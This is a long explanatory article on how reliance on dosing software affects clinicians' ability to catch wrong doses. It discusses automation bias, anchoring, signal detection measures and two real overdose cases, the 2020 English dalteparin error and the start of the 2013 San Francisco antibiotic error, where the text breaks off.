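# How reliance on dosing software affects clinicians' ability to recognise a wrong dose

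## Dosing software and the plausible dose

Dosing software is any program that proposes, calculates or pre-fills the dose of a drug. Hospital staff mostly use it within an electronic prescribing system, where doctors order drugs, pharmacists check the orders and nurses record what they have given. It also runs on infusion pumps, on websites and, lately, in chatbots. The software does much of the arithmetic and prevents many arithmetical mistakes. But clinicians who used to work out a dose now read one that is already on the screen, and the hospital expects them to notice when it is wrong for the patient.

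After years of software doses that were nearly all correct, a clinician may fail to stop a wrong one because she doesn't notice the error, or because she notices or half notices it but defers to the software. The drug chart looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. More pharmacology teaching does little for a nurse who knew the dose was odd and gave it because the computer had approved it.

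### How software arrives at a dose

The simplest dosing software does no calculation. The hospital stores a default dose chosen for a typical patient, and the system fills it in for every patient unless the prescriber changes it. A weight-based formula multiplies the patient's recorded weight by a fixed amount per kilogram, ideally up to a set maximum. If the recorded weight is wrong, the dose will be wrong too. For example, entering a weight in pounds as kilograms more than doubles the dose.

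For a few drugs, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, a program fits a model of how the body clears the drug to levels measured in the patient's own blood, then uses it to compute the next dose. A learned policy is a rule that a machine-learning program has extracted from the records of many earlier patients. It maps the patient's present state (blood pressure, laboratory results and so on) to a dose. No person wrote the rule, and often nobody can say which feature of the patient led to a given dose. A chatbot writes a sentence containing a dose, based on patterns in its training text and, in some products, on documents it looks up. Its characteristic fault is confabulation, which means producing a fluent statement with no basis. *Black Box Warning*, an article on chatbots in infectious-disease medicine, warns that readers easily overlook confabulations because people tend to defer to automated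 aids.

A clinician can work out a weight-based formula by hand, but few could do the same with a fitted model, and with a learned policy or a chatbot there may be no calculation to repeat. The clinician can then only judge whether the dose looks reasonable for this patient, which requires some idea of a reasonable dose before seeing the software's answer.

### The plausible dose range

The plausible dose range is the set of doses of a drug that would be reasonable for a particular patient, given their weight, age, organ function, reason for treatment and response to earlier doses.

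Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is an easy example. bpacnz, a New Zealand body that advises prescribers, gives the oral dose for children as 15 mg/kg, with a maximum of 1 g at a time and 60 mg/kg a day. *Weight based dosing for Paracetamol in children*, from the Irish health service (HSE), converts the same 15 mg/kg into millilitres of syrup. A 12 kg child should therefore get 180 mg, which is 7.5 ml of the weaker syrup. If the software fills in the adult dose of 1,000 mg, that is 83 mg/kg, more than five times the correct dose and above the child's 720 mg limit for the whole day. Anyone who knows the per-kilogram dose and checks the child's weight can catch the error. bpacnz also cautions that the calculation can exceed the adult dose in heavier children; at 70 kg, it gives 1,050 mg.

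A wrong dose is harder to recognise with enoxaparin, an injected drug that treats and prevents blood clots. The usual treatment dose is 1 mg/kg every 12 hours, so 80 mg twice a day is ordinary for an 80 kg adult. The kidneys clear much of the drug, so if they fail, it builds up and may cause bleeding. In the US label for the brand Lovenox, sanofi-aventis (2011) instructs prescribers to adjust the dose when creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter the blood, is below 30 ml per minute. The adjusted treatment dose is 1 mg/kg once a day, as shown for older patients with a heart attack in a dosing chart from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. An 80 kg patient with severe kidney failure should therefore get 80 mg a day, and an order for 80 mg twice a day would give double that amount.

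The child's dose is obviously absurd. The enoxaparin dose is a normal one for the drug, and a ward nurse may have correctly given the same dose to another patient that morning. Familiarity with the drug, if anything, makes the error easier to miss. Only someone who connects the order with the kidney result will see that the dose is wrong for this patient.

### Failing to see and failing to object

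Researchers who study how people check automated advice use signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, because it separates the ability to detect an error from the willingness to act on it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who must spot inaccurate or unfair outputs. In dosing, sensitivity is how well a clinician can tell wrong doses from right ones, and the threshold for objecting is how strong a doubt must be before she stops or questions a dose.

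Take 100 recommended doses, 10 of them wrong, and three imaginary clinicians who each review all 100.

| Clinician | Wrong doses queried (of 10) | Wrong doses let through | Right doses queried (of 90) | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 7 | 3 | 6 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Baker | 4 | 6 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Costa | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Baker and Costa let the same six errors through, so a hospital that counted only missed errors would rate them equal. Baker objects often, but she can barely tell right doses from wrong ones and is nearly as likely to object to either. Urging her to speak up would mostly produce more telephone calls about correct prescriptions. Costa can tell wrong doses from right ones as well as Adams can, and she is right four out of five times when she objects, but she needs to be far surer than Adams before she does so.

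The last two columns follow from the counts. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, sets out the standard formulas. Let H be the share of wrong doses that the clinician queries and F the share of right doses that she queries, and let z turn a proportion into its position on the standard bell curve (z is 0 for one half and about −1 for 16%). Then

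d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For Costa, H is 0.4 and F is 1/90, so the z values are −0.25 and −2.29, which gives a d′ of 2.0 and a c of 1.3. A reviewer who caught all ten errors would have an infinite d′, so analysts usually add half a case to each count. In practice, ten errors are too few to measure any reviewer's ability, because a single lucky catch changes the result a good deal.

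Raw accuracy is a poor guide here because it treats an overdose that reaches the patient and an unnecessary call to the pharmacy as equally serious. Costa handles 93 of the 100 doses correctly and Adams only 91, but Adams does better if a missed error is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a needless query, as it surely is for most drugs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues more generally that the usual measures in research on AI assistance, performance and agreement rates, fail to reveal whether a tool's design has shifted the user's threshold.

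*Measuring the Human Contribution* also gives a rule for setting the threshold, based on how rare errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If there are nine right doses for every wrong one, and missing an error is as bad as making a needless query, the clinician should object only if what she sees is at least nine times as probable for a wrong dose as for a right one. If missing an error is thirty times as bad, the required ratio drops to 0.3, and she should object even when the dose looks more likely right than wrong. The threshold therefore rises as errors become rarer and falls as they become more dangerous. A clinician who has watched thousands of correct doses go by will be reminded every day that errors are rare, but hardly ever that they are dangerous.

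Calibration is a separate measure of how closely clinicians' confidence in their judgments about doses matches how often those judgments are correct. Of the 95 doses Costa passes, 89 (94%) are right. She is well calibrated if she feels about 94% sure of the doses she passes, and overconfident if she feels 99% sure. Good calibration does not imply good sensitivity. A clinician who says she is 90% sure that each of the 100 doses is right is perfectly calibrated on average, because 90 of them are right, but she has detected none of the wrong ones.

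Software seems able to raise clinicians' confidence without good reason. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a crossover study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. Their confidence rose with the AI even when they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. Calibration worsened overall, and in about a third of cases the rise in confidence was unjustified. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the support tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% when it did not, but their confidence did not follow the tool's accuracy. Their confidence was slightly higher with the tool on, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .058). Both studies concern diagnosis. A dose is a number that can be checked against a range,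 which might make misplaced confidence easier to correct, or might give it a false appearance of precision.

### Automation bias, anchoring and deskilling

Automation bias means relying on a computer's output instead of looking for and weighing the information oneself. The term comes from Linda Skitka and colleagues, who in 1999 watched students in a simulated cockpit follow unreliable computer advice. The bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A clinician makes a commission error when she follows wrong advice. For example, the software proposes enoxaparin 80 mg twice a day and she signs without checking the kidney result, which is one click away. She makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the software did not flag it. For example, she types the same dose herself, sees no warning and assumes the dose is right.

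The most cited attempt to measure the effect is a systematic review by Kate Goddard and her doctoral supervisors, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt, which forms a chapter of her thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012). She kept 74 papers out of 13,821, many of the 74 from aviation, and only four were similar enough to pool. In those four studies, people who saw erroneous computer output made the corresponding mistake in 231 of 427 opportunities (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for people who worked without it. These results are the source of the widely repeated figure that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

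The number is weaker evidence about dosing than it is often taken to be. In three of the four studies, doctors read electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Only the fourth involved drug orders. Nurses checked orders for continuous infusions for children, and missed 38 of 72 errors in computer-generated orders and 29 of 72 in handwritten ones. Chance could explain the difference. The nurses were also checking tidy printed orders without any advice, so the study did not test whether they would accept a recommendation.

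Doctors who never saw the bad advice still made the same mistakes in 42% of cases, so agreement with wrong software is not by itself evidence that the software misled anyone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* shows the same problem in diagnosis. Physicians' first diagnosis matched a wrong AI suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) when they could see the suggestion, and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) when it was hidden from them. The 56.9% alone would look like the rate of over-reliance, but the comparison suggests that showing the suggestion raised agreement by perhaps 16 percentage points, and the study was too small to rule out no effect.

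A stricter measure is the rate of negative consultations, in which someone changes a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice. Goddard found four studies that reported this rate, which ranged from 6% to 11% of cases. Advice can cause these errors and still improve accuracy overall. In one of the four studies, on computerised diagnosis, doctors changed their answer from wrong to right in 12% of cases and from right to wrong in 6%.

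Goddard then ran her own prescribing experiment. Twenty-six British general practitioners each wrote prescriptions for 20 invented patients, saw advice that was correct 70% of the time, and could then revise their answers. Correct prescriptions rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. The doctors switched from a right prescription to a wrong one in 5.2% of the 520 cases. That figure understates the effect of wrong advice, because only 156 cases carried it and the doctors had probably begun with the right answer in about half of those. If all 27 or so switches followed wrong advice, doctors who had started with the right prescription abandoned it roughly one time in three when the advice was wrong.

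*Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the patient received unnecessary drugs to steady the heartbeat or thin the blood.

Seniority protects people only partly. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found automation bias in both novices and experts and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. That conclusion is a little too strong, because Goddard's review had found conflicting results on training, with one study reporting fewer commission errors after it. Experience does seem to help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, recounts an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The experimenters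 made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Anchoring is narrower. The clinician thinks for herself but stays too close to a number she has already seen, which may be yesterday's dose on a paper chart rather than a figure on a screen. Psychologists measure this effect as the weight of advice, which is the distance someone moves from her first estimate towards the advice, divided by the whole distance between the two. A doctor who has 100 mg in mind, sees 200 mg on the screen and orders 140 mg has given the advice a weight of 0.4. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that people typically move about 30% of the way, and that moving half-way is generally sensible when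 the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. A positive weight is therefore no proof of error, but it does harm when the advice is badly wrong. A doctor who starts from the right dose and moves half-way towards a tenfold overdose orders more than five times the right dose.

Rosbach and colleagues measured both effects in the same people. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. In 7% of cases, experts abandoned a correct first answer and followed wrong AI guidance. The AI's estimates also influenced the final estimates generally, almost as strongly as the experts' own earlier ones did. Time pressure did not make the reversals more frequent, but it made them larger and strengthened the AI's general influence. Because the readings were two weeks apart,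 some of the reversals may only reflect variation in an expert's own judgement.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a tool takes over the task. Switching the software off distinguishes deskilling from automation bias and anchoring. A clinician with only automation bias will go back to looking things up, and one who was anchored will no longer see the suggested dose, but a deskilled clinician still cannot work out the dose. Deskilling therefore lowers sensitivity, but slowly. Automation bias can cause harm within a single order, because a prescriber may never open the kidney results, or may open them, feel uneasy and sign anyway. Fairly few studies have examined whether clinicians have in fact lost the ability to calculate or recognise doses.

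### When deferring is reasonable

If the software is right more often than the clinician, and she cannot tell when she is right and it is wrong, she should still usually defer to it.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines how people respond to AI advice, using ten datasets with about 41,000 human judgements. The subjects included skin lesions, colonoscopies, faked videos and hotel reviews, but not doses. The AI was right 77% of the time. People took its advice in only 34% of cases when it correctly contradicted them, and kept their own answer in 80% of cases when it was wrong to contradict them. Rejecting correct advice was therefore a more common failing than accepting wrong advice.

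Under their model, such habits can leave a clinician less accurate than the software she uses. Suppose a clinician working alone picks the right one of two doses in 80 cases out of 100, the software does so in 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 72 cases, only the software in 18, and only the clinician in 8. If she behaves like the people in Berger's data, she accepts about 6 of the 18 corrections and resists about 6 of the 8 errors, finishing with about 84 or 85 right answers. If she accepted every recommendation, she would have 90. To do better than that while still resisting four in five of the errors, she would have to accept nearly two-thirds of the valid corrections.

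This finding may not carry over fully to the ward. Berger and colleagues counted a disagreement when a person's initial choice opposed the AI's, and people are attached to their own answers. A prescriber who opens an order with the dose already filled in may never have formed their own answer.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the common definition of good reliance as accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, because it judges the decision by facts the person may not have had. They instead compare the person's performance with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Part of the shortfall comes from following the advice too often or too seldom overall. The rest, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases. They calculate this loss as how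 much better the ideal decision-maker would have done while accepting the same number of recommendations. A clinician who defers to dosing software 95% of the time may have the rate about right and still be deferring on the wrong patients.

An average can mislead when it comes to that second loss. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and at the end of a shift. Suppose that enoxaparin software is right for 90 patients in 100, made up of 88 of the 90 whose kidneys work and 2 of the 10 whose kidneys do not. Deferring to the software is sound for the first group but dangerous for the second, and the prescriber can tell which group her patient is in only by checking the kidney result.

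## The dalteparin overdose in England, 2020

In March 2020, a four-year-old girl in an English hospital received five doses of dalteparin, an injected drug that prevents and treats blood clots, in one weekend. Each was ten times the intended dose. At least six of the staff who handled the order thought the dose looked high. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), which investigated safety failures in the health service without assigning blame, published its findings in February 2022 as *Weight-based medication errors in children*, in which the girl is called Felicity. HSIB interviewed staff about what they had thought as well as what they had done, so the case offers some evidence on whether people failed to see the error or saw it and deferred.

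### How 1,500 units became 15,000

Felicity had a complex heart condition and a history of strokes and bleeding in the brain. On 10 March a scan showed a clot in her right leg. Treating it risked another bleed, so her specialists discussed the plan and settled it by email on the morning of Friday 13 March. She was to have 100 units of dalteparin per kilogram twice a day, the dose given in the British National Formulary for Children, the standard British reference on children's medicines. The email did not go to the ward's nurses or pharmacists.

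A junior doctor looked up the dalteparin dose and calculated it by hand. At 100 units/kg, Felicity's weight of 15.2 kg gave 1,520 units, which he rounded down to 1,500. He then typed the drug's name into the electronic prescribing system and chose a syringe of 15,000 units from a list headed "Adult A-Z, Quick List". The next screen had 15,000 already in the dose field. He meant to change it to 1,500 but either forgot or mistyped the number, and he confirmed the order on the following screen. The ward was quiet and nobody interrupted him. The order came to about 987 units/kg, and would have been the right dose for a patient weighing 150 kg.

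The software supplied this dose as a default, the contents of an adult syringe. It did not calculate the dose or recommend it for Felicity. The system included a weight-based calculator, but it could not run because nobody had entered Felicity's weight, and the doctor told HSIB that he had never heard of anyone using it. He had just worked out the right dose himself and intended to order it, so he was not deferring to the computer. HSIB's adviser on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, described the slip as a "mode error", in which the system let a doctor treating a child select an adult dose.

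The hospital had used the system for adults since 2012 and had brought it to this ward, the first children's ward to use it, only ten months before. Pharmacists had not managed to finish a children's preset for dalteparin, because the system could not round a dose that fell between two standard ones. The product they wanted doctors to pick was greyed out on the list. The doctor had to remember to take a zero off a number already on the screen, whereas on a paper chart he would have written down the dose he had worked out. Tenfold errors also happen on paper charts, mostly through misplaced decimal points, and errors on paper were one of the hospital's reasons for extending the system to children.

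At another hospital, the system generally filled in a low dose for the prescriber to increase, so a prescriber who forgot to change it would give the child too little rather than too much. Staff at a third hospital said their system would have blocked Felicity's order until someone overrode it.

### The pharmacist and the telephone call

A specialist pharmacist checked the order next. She thought the dose was high and consulted the formulary, but she saw the "15" without registering that it meant 15,000, not 1,500. She normally worked out the dose herself but did not that day. She had lost part of the morning to a distressing event outside work, one colleague was on leave, and she was checking the order in a noisy pharmacy office instead of on the ward. She also knew that Felicity's medicines had been delayed before. Nobody had told her about the new plan, and the last she had heard, Felicity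 was to have a different drug.

HSIB gives a second account of her reasoning that does not quite fit the first. She wondered how the nurses would measure the dose, since they normally drew the drug from a vial and diluted it, and then realised that 15,000 units came in a ready-filled syringe. If this account is right, she did see the number at some point, and the matching syringe may have made it look more legitimate. Either way, her approval put a green tick and her name beside the order.

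The technician who prepared the order had no concerns about the dose. Someone from pharmacy then apparently telephoned the ward. Nurse 1 told HSIB that the caller had recognised the dose was high, but had said it was approved and the ward need not worry. Nurse 1 had not spoken to the caller herself. Nobody recorded the call, and HSIB could find out little more about it.

### Five doses and seven nurses

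Two nurses had to check each dose before one of them gave it. The table lists the doubts that HSIB records and what settled them.

| Dose | Nurses | Doubt | What reassured them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 19:08 | 1 and 2 | Nurse 2 questioned the large dose | The reported pharmacy call; the haematology note |
| Saturday 06:35 | 3 and 4 | Nurse 4 remarked that the dose was very high | The note; the pharmacist's check; Nurse 3's assurances; Felicity's name on the box; the need to treat a clot |
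| Saturday 22:00 | 3 and 5 | Nurse 5 called it a "whacking" dose and found it very high against the formulary | The note; the pharmacist's check; experience of very ill children receiving unusual doses |
| Sunday 06:18 | 3 and 5 | None recorded | The same two nurses had given the previous dose |
| Sunday 17:50 | 6 and 7 | Nurse 6 had queried the dose at the morning handover; the formulary showed it was out of range | Apparent approval by doctors, pharmacy and haematology |

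The haematology note was a comment, "as per discussion with haematology", that the junior doctor had typed beside the order. He often added such comments to answer nurses' questions about doses in advance, because they might have no doctor to ask at night. A haematologist (a specialist in blood) had helped to settle the plan, but had agreed to 100 units/kg. Anyone reading the comment next to 15,000 units, a dose that nobody had intended, would take it as approval of that number.

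Staff got much of their remaining reassurance from one another. Nurse 3 helped to give three doses in a row. When Nurse 6 questioned the dose on Sunday morning, Nurse 3 explained that doctors, pharmacy and haematology had all verified it. By then Felicity had also received the dose four times, which made it look more normal. HSIB heard that staff at this hospital often skipped the comparison with the formulary if a child had already had the dose.

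Most of the nurses said it was not unusual on this ward to give a dose that differed from the one published in the formulary, because the children were so ill. A dose outside the formulary's range was therefore weak evidence of a mistake. One member of staff said that they had all known the dalteparin dose was high "but had a legitimate reason for it".

Tiredness and short staffing probably contributed to the error. The two nurses who gave the first dose were near the end of a 12-hour shift and described themselves as "shattered" by the time they left. When only two registered nurses were on duty, someone had to watch the patients, so one nurse often prepared a drug alone and called the other in at the end.

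### The ward rounds

Senior doctors saw Felicity on both days of the weekend without finding the error. On Saturday, a consultant discussed her medicines on his ward round but did not open the electronic prescription. He normally looked through the paper charts at the bedside and was unfamiliar with the new system. He knew from the email that the dose was 100 units/kg, and saw no reason to check it. Another consultant complained that he used to be able to flip open a paper chart in a moment, but now had to log into three systems.

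A registrar, a doctor one rank below consultant, led the Sunday round, and again nobody checked the electronic order. HSIB is inconsistent about the written notes, saying in one place that it cannot tell whether the handwritten dose is 100 or 1,000 units/kg and in another that the notes recorded the correct dose. If they did, they differed from the electronic order before the fifth dose, and nobody compared the two.

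The doctors had the right rate per kilogram in mind and did not look at the total ordered, while the nurses saw the total but apparently did not look at the email with the plan, which was meant to be in Felicity's paper records. Doctors and nurses both assumed that a pharmacist had checked the dose, but no pharmacist visited the ward at weekends. A second specialist pharmacist told HSIB that if the doctor had made the same mistake at the start of the week, someone would almost certainly have caught it by the next morning.

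### Missing cues and imagined warnings

The electronic system removed a sign that an order was for a child, which HSIB describes under the heading "loss of cues". Pharmacy staff used to copy prescriptions by hand onto worksheets, yellow for adults and pink for children. The new system printed every worksheet on white paper, and nothing on the sheet identified the patient as a child. An adult syringe on a pink sheet might have made the technician stop, but HSIB presents this only as a possibility, and nobody tested it.

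A change like this can lower a person's sensitivity to wrong doses without any loss of skill. The technician may have known as much about children's doses as before, but no longer had the coloured sheet as a reminder to apply that knowledge. A test of dose knowledge would not detect the lower sensitivity, because the test paper would have to state that the patient was a child.

Staff expected protection that the system did not provide. One prescriber had expected that after someone entered a weight and a dose, "the system should say this doesn't add up". Few of the clinicians realised that warnings depended on how each hospital had set up the software. This hospital had set no limit for dalteparin. On visits to this hospital and others, HSIB found that staff could enter potentially fatal doses as test cases without triggering an alert.

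Such a belief makes omission errors more likely, because a prescriber who expects a warning will take its absence to mean that the dose is acceptable. However, HSIB did not establish that anyone passed Felicity's dose because no warning appeared. The reasons the nurses gave were about other people: the haematologists, the pharmacist and the colleagues who had already given the drug.

### How Nurse 8 found the error

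At about 10 p.m. on Sunday, Nurse 8 was preparing dalteparin for another patient. The banner on Felicity's box was purple instead of the usual orange because the ward did not normally stock that strength. Nurse 8 thought this odd but did not act on it at once. Twenty minutes later, the junior doctor examined Felicity because there was blood in fluid from her stomach. Staff put the bleeding down to irritation from her feeding tube. Between 3:00 and 3:30 a.m., she vomited heavily, bringing up blood.

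Nurse 8 thought about the box again during her break. She knew from memory that the usual dose was 100 units/kg and that she rarely gave a child more than 5,000 units in all. She opened the electronic order, checked the dose against the formulary and looked in the paper records, where she remembered seeing the specialists' email. She then told a registrar in intensive care, who had the nurses withhold the morning dose. A blood test of the drug's effect, due at nine that morning, would probably have exposed the overdose, but only after a sixth injection.

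A scan showed a new bleed on the right side of Felicity's brain. HSIB concluded that the overdose had contributed to it. Her family told the investigators that she could walk and speak before that hospital stay but had been unable to do either since. She had also had strokes and another bleed in the preceding months, so the overdose may not account for all of her disability.

HSIB's adviser thought that Nurse 8 found the error because she came across three independent signs before she read the haematology note: the purple box, the blood in the stomach fluid and the bloody vomit. That is plausible, but the overdose probably caused the bleeding behind the last two signs, so she found the error partly because it had already done harm. The other nurses had handled the same purple box. Nurse 8 may also have noticed the error because she remembered the normal dose, could compare two boxes, or had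 a quiet half-hour in which she was not trying to get a late injection given, and one case is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Lost dose sense or doubts explained away

The pharmacist and Nurses 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 all recognised at some point that 15,000 units was a high dose, and at least two pairs of nurses confirmed this in the formulary. This suggests that the staff had mostly kept their sense of a reasonable dose but lacked a strong enough reason to stop. In signal detection terms, the problem was mostly their threshold for objecting, which the note and the earlier approvals had raised.

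Fear of senior staff does not seem to be the main explanation. HSIB's adviser found no unwillingness to challenge others, and the junior doctor said he could ask about a dose three times without anyone minding. But the nurses discussed their doubts with each other. HSIB does not describe any of the first seven nurses calling the prescriber or haematology, and nursing staff said they would not commonly challenge a haematologist. A call to either would probably have resolved their doubts within minutes.

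A weak sense of dose may still have contributed. Specialists might well intend a dose half as much again as usual for a sick child with a clot, but this dose was about ten times the usual amount. Dividing 15,000 units by 15.2 kg gives nearly 1,000 units/kg, against 100 in the formulary. HSIB does not mention anyone doing that division before Nurse 8. Staff may have seen that the dose was too big without grasping by how much, and so accepted an explanation that could account for only a modest excess.

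Nothing suggests that the software caused this weakness. The ward had used it for only ten months and still had paper charts for some drugs. The doctor calculated the dose correctly, and the pharmacist usually did such sums herself. Some nurses knew the dalteparin dose by heart, and the others said they seldom used the drug, which would also have been true with paper charts.

HSIB began its investigation in August 2020, five months after the event. By then everyone knew the outcome, so people may have remembered more doubt than they felt at the time. A single wrong dose is also weak evidence of the nurses' sensitivity, which depends partly on how often they queried correct doses. The doctor's habit of writing reassuring notes suggests that they queried doses fairly often.

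### The heuristic trap

HSIB's adviser called what happened to the nurses a "heuristic trap". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort by using only some of the available information. It becomes a trap when that information has nothing to do with the danger. Here the rule was roughly that a dose is safe if experts have discussed it, and the danger was the number 15,000.

According to the adviser, a nurse who doubted the dose had to decide whether it was unusual but right, as doses on this ward often were, or whether the doctor, the pharmacist and the haematologists had all made a mistake. The first explanation was easier to imagine, so it seemed more likely. The haematology note also looked like the best single piece of evidence, and nurses who found it gave less weight to everything else, including the formulary. Anyone who had doubts later saw the same note and a growing list of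 people who had accepted it. The adviser calls this a "follow the leader" effect. He also calls it anchoring, though in a looser sense than staying too close to a number, since the nurses relied too heavily on a sentence about who had approved the dose.

The nurses' reasoning would have been sound if the approvals had been independent. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten very high doses on such a ward is a mistake, and that a competent checker misses one mistake in five. If three people each checked the dose from scratch and approved it, the chance that it is still wrong is about 1 in 1,100. If only the first checked it and the other two relied on that check, the chance is about 1 in 46. The two situations can look identical on a nurse's screen. In Felicity's case, it is doubtful that there was even one real check, because the pharmacist did not do her usual calculation and the haematologists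 never saw the order.

This analysis fits the interviews well, but the adviser developed it afterwards to explain them. The adviser asks whether the nurses would have stopped the dose if the comment box had been empty, but only an experiment could answer that question.

HSIB also distinguishes checking, which means confirming that the syringe's contents match the prescription, from verification, which means testing whether the prescription is appropriate for the patient against a standard such as the formulary. A perfect check would have passed all five of Felicity's doses, because each syringe contained exactly the 15,000 units that the doctor had ordered. Under the hospital's written procedure, both nurses were supposed to verify the prescription and do any calculation separately. But they did not always calculate, and one nurse said she had never been taught how to check medicines during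 her training.

The distinction explains only part of the failure. Nurses 5, 6 and 7 gave Felicity the drug even though verification against the formulary had correctly shown that the dose was far too high or out of range. The procedure evidently lacked a rule about what to do next, such as holding the dose until the prescriber had confirmed the number itself. More generally, HSIB found limited research on whether a second nurse adds much protection.

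### Recommendations and what followed

HSIB made five recommendations. It asked the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health (RCPCH) to set out good practice for reviewing medicines on ward rounds, and the national research funder to consider studies of second checks. It asked the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) to explain to manufacturers their duties under medical device law. It asked NHS Digital and NHSX, which then oversaw health service technology, to promote the existing rules on digital safety, and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, to consider covering those rules in its inspections. None of the five recommendations called for dose limits or automatic weight-based calculation in systems used for children.

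HSIB also said, in less formal advice, that hospitals using one system for adults and children should assess the risks, so that nobody had to alter an adult dose to suit a child. They should also decide what staff should use comment boxes for. NHSX had told the investigators that removing the boxes was not feasible and might cause harm.

Some of this work was done. The college published its ward-round guideline, *Medication safety*, in 2023, and the research funder commissioned work on double-checking. The MHRA contacted each manufacturer about the legal status of its product. In January 2023 it issued *Electronic Prescribing and Medicines Administration Systems*, a notice asking staff to report dosing errors involving such software through its Yellow Card scheme. The hospital withdrew its children's services from the rollout while it waited for a different system, though the overdose was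 not the direct reason.

*Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, published in May 2026 by HSIB's successor, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), reported that the MHRA said it had never received a Yellow Card about a prescribing system. One likely reason is that the scheme accepts software reports only about medical devices. The 2023 notice had described prescribing systems intended for a medical purpose as likely to be devices, but the MHRA told HSSIB that many might not qualify. Manufacturers decide whether their own products qualify, and no regulator routinely reviews their decisions.

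Responsibility for the doses that a system offers is still divided. In a reply that HSIB published in 2022, the Care Quality Commission said the root cause lay in design and licensing, which were outside its powers. Several manufacturers told HSSIB that they were responsible for their software only until a hospital configured it. Felicity's hospital went wrong in configuring its software, and configuration still varies widely. HSSIB cites a national testing programme which found that hospitals using the same manufacturer's product differed markedly in how well they guarded against prescribing risks.

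The rules that NHS Digital was to promote require manufacturers and hospitals to document the hazards of such software and how they control them. HSSIB found that nobody enforced the rules nationally. In August 2026, researchers quoted in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026) concluded that health service organisations in England were "systematically failing to comply" with them. The health service consulted on revising the rules until 11 September 2026.

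In *Safe and effective dose management in electronic prescribing and medicines administration systems* (April 2026), the RCPCH and a group of paediatric pharmacists reviewed the responses to Felicity's case and concluded that for prescribers and patients "nothing has materially changed". They want systems to calculate children's doses and set limits from the children's formulary, taking account of the child's size and illness, and to hide adult options from anyone prescribing for a child. They also criticise HSIB for giving too little detail on the decision support that children need. A month later, HSSIB found that there was no national minimum set of safety requirements for prescribing systems and recommended creating one.

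## The antibiotic overdose in San Francisco, 2013

In 2013, a nurse at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ tablets of a common antibiotic instead of one. Unlike Felicity's hospital in England, UCSF had a dose limit for the prescribed drug and a working weight calculation. It also had a dispensing robot and barcode scanning, but none of these safeguards prevented the overdose.

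Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, heard about the case at a hospital review meeting. He interviewed the staff and the family and made the case the core of his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015), which calls the boy Pablo Garcia. He said in Healthcare Informatics' *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor* (2015) that the doctor, nurse and pharmacists had asked him to change their names. Nearly every published account is based on Wachter's, so the retellings do not corroborate one another. He was also writing about his own employer, and his interviews recorded what people remembered after they knew the outcome.

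### How 160 mg became 38½ tablets

Pablo had come in for a routine colonoscopy. He had NEMO deficiency syndrome, a rare genetic disease that causes bowel problems and repeated infections. At home he took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day. Wachter says in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015) that "everybody knew" this dose. Septra combines two drugs, and doctors state its dose as the amount of one of them, trimethoprim, which was 160 mg in Pablo's tablet.

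Pablo weighed about 38.6 kg, and the doctor first ordered the drug by weight. In a comment on Rough Type, technology writer Nicholas Carr's blog, a reader of Wachter's account reconstructed the dose as about 193 mg, using 5 mg/kg. The 160 mg tablet Pablo already took was 17% below that, and the hospital's rounding rule didn't allow the pharmacist to make so large a change himself, so he sent the order back and asked for 160 mg.

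The doctor typed 160, but with the computer set to milligrams per kilogram instead of milligrams, a mistake that Wachter told Lean Blog is not hard to make. The software therefore multiplied the number by Pablo's weight:

160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg

6,176 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.6 tablets

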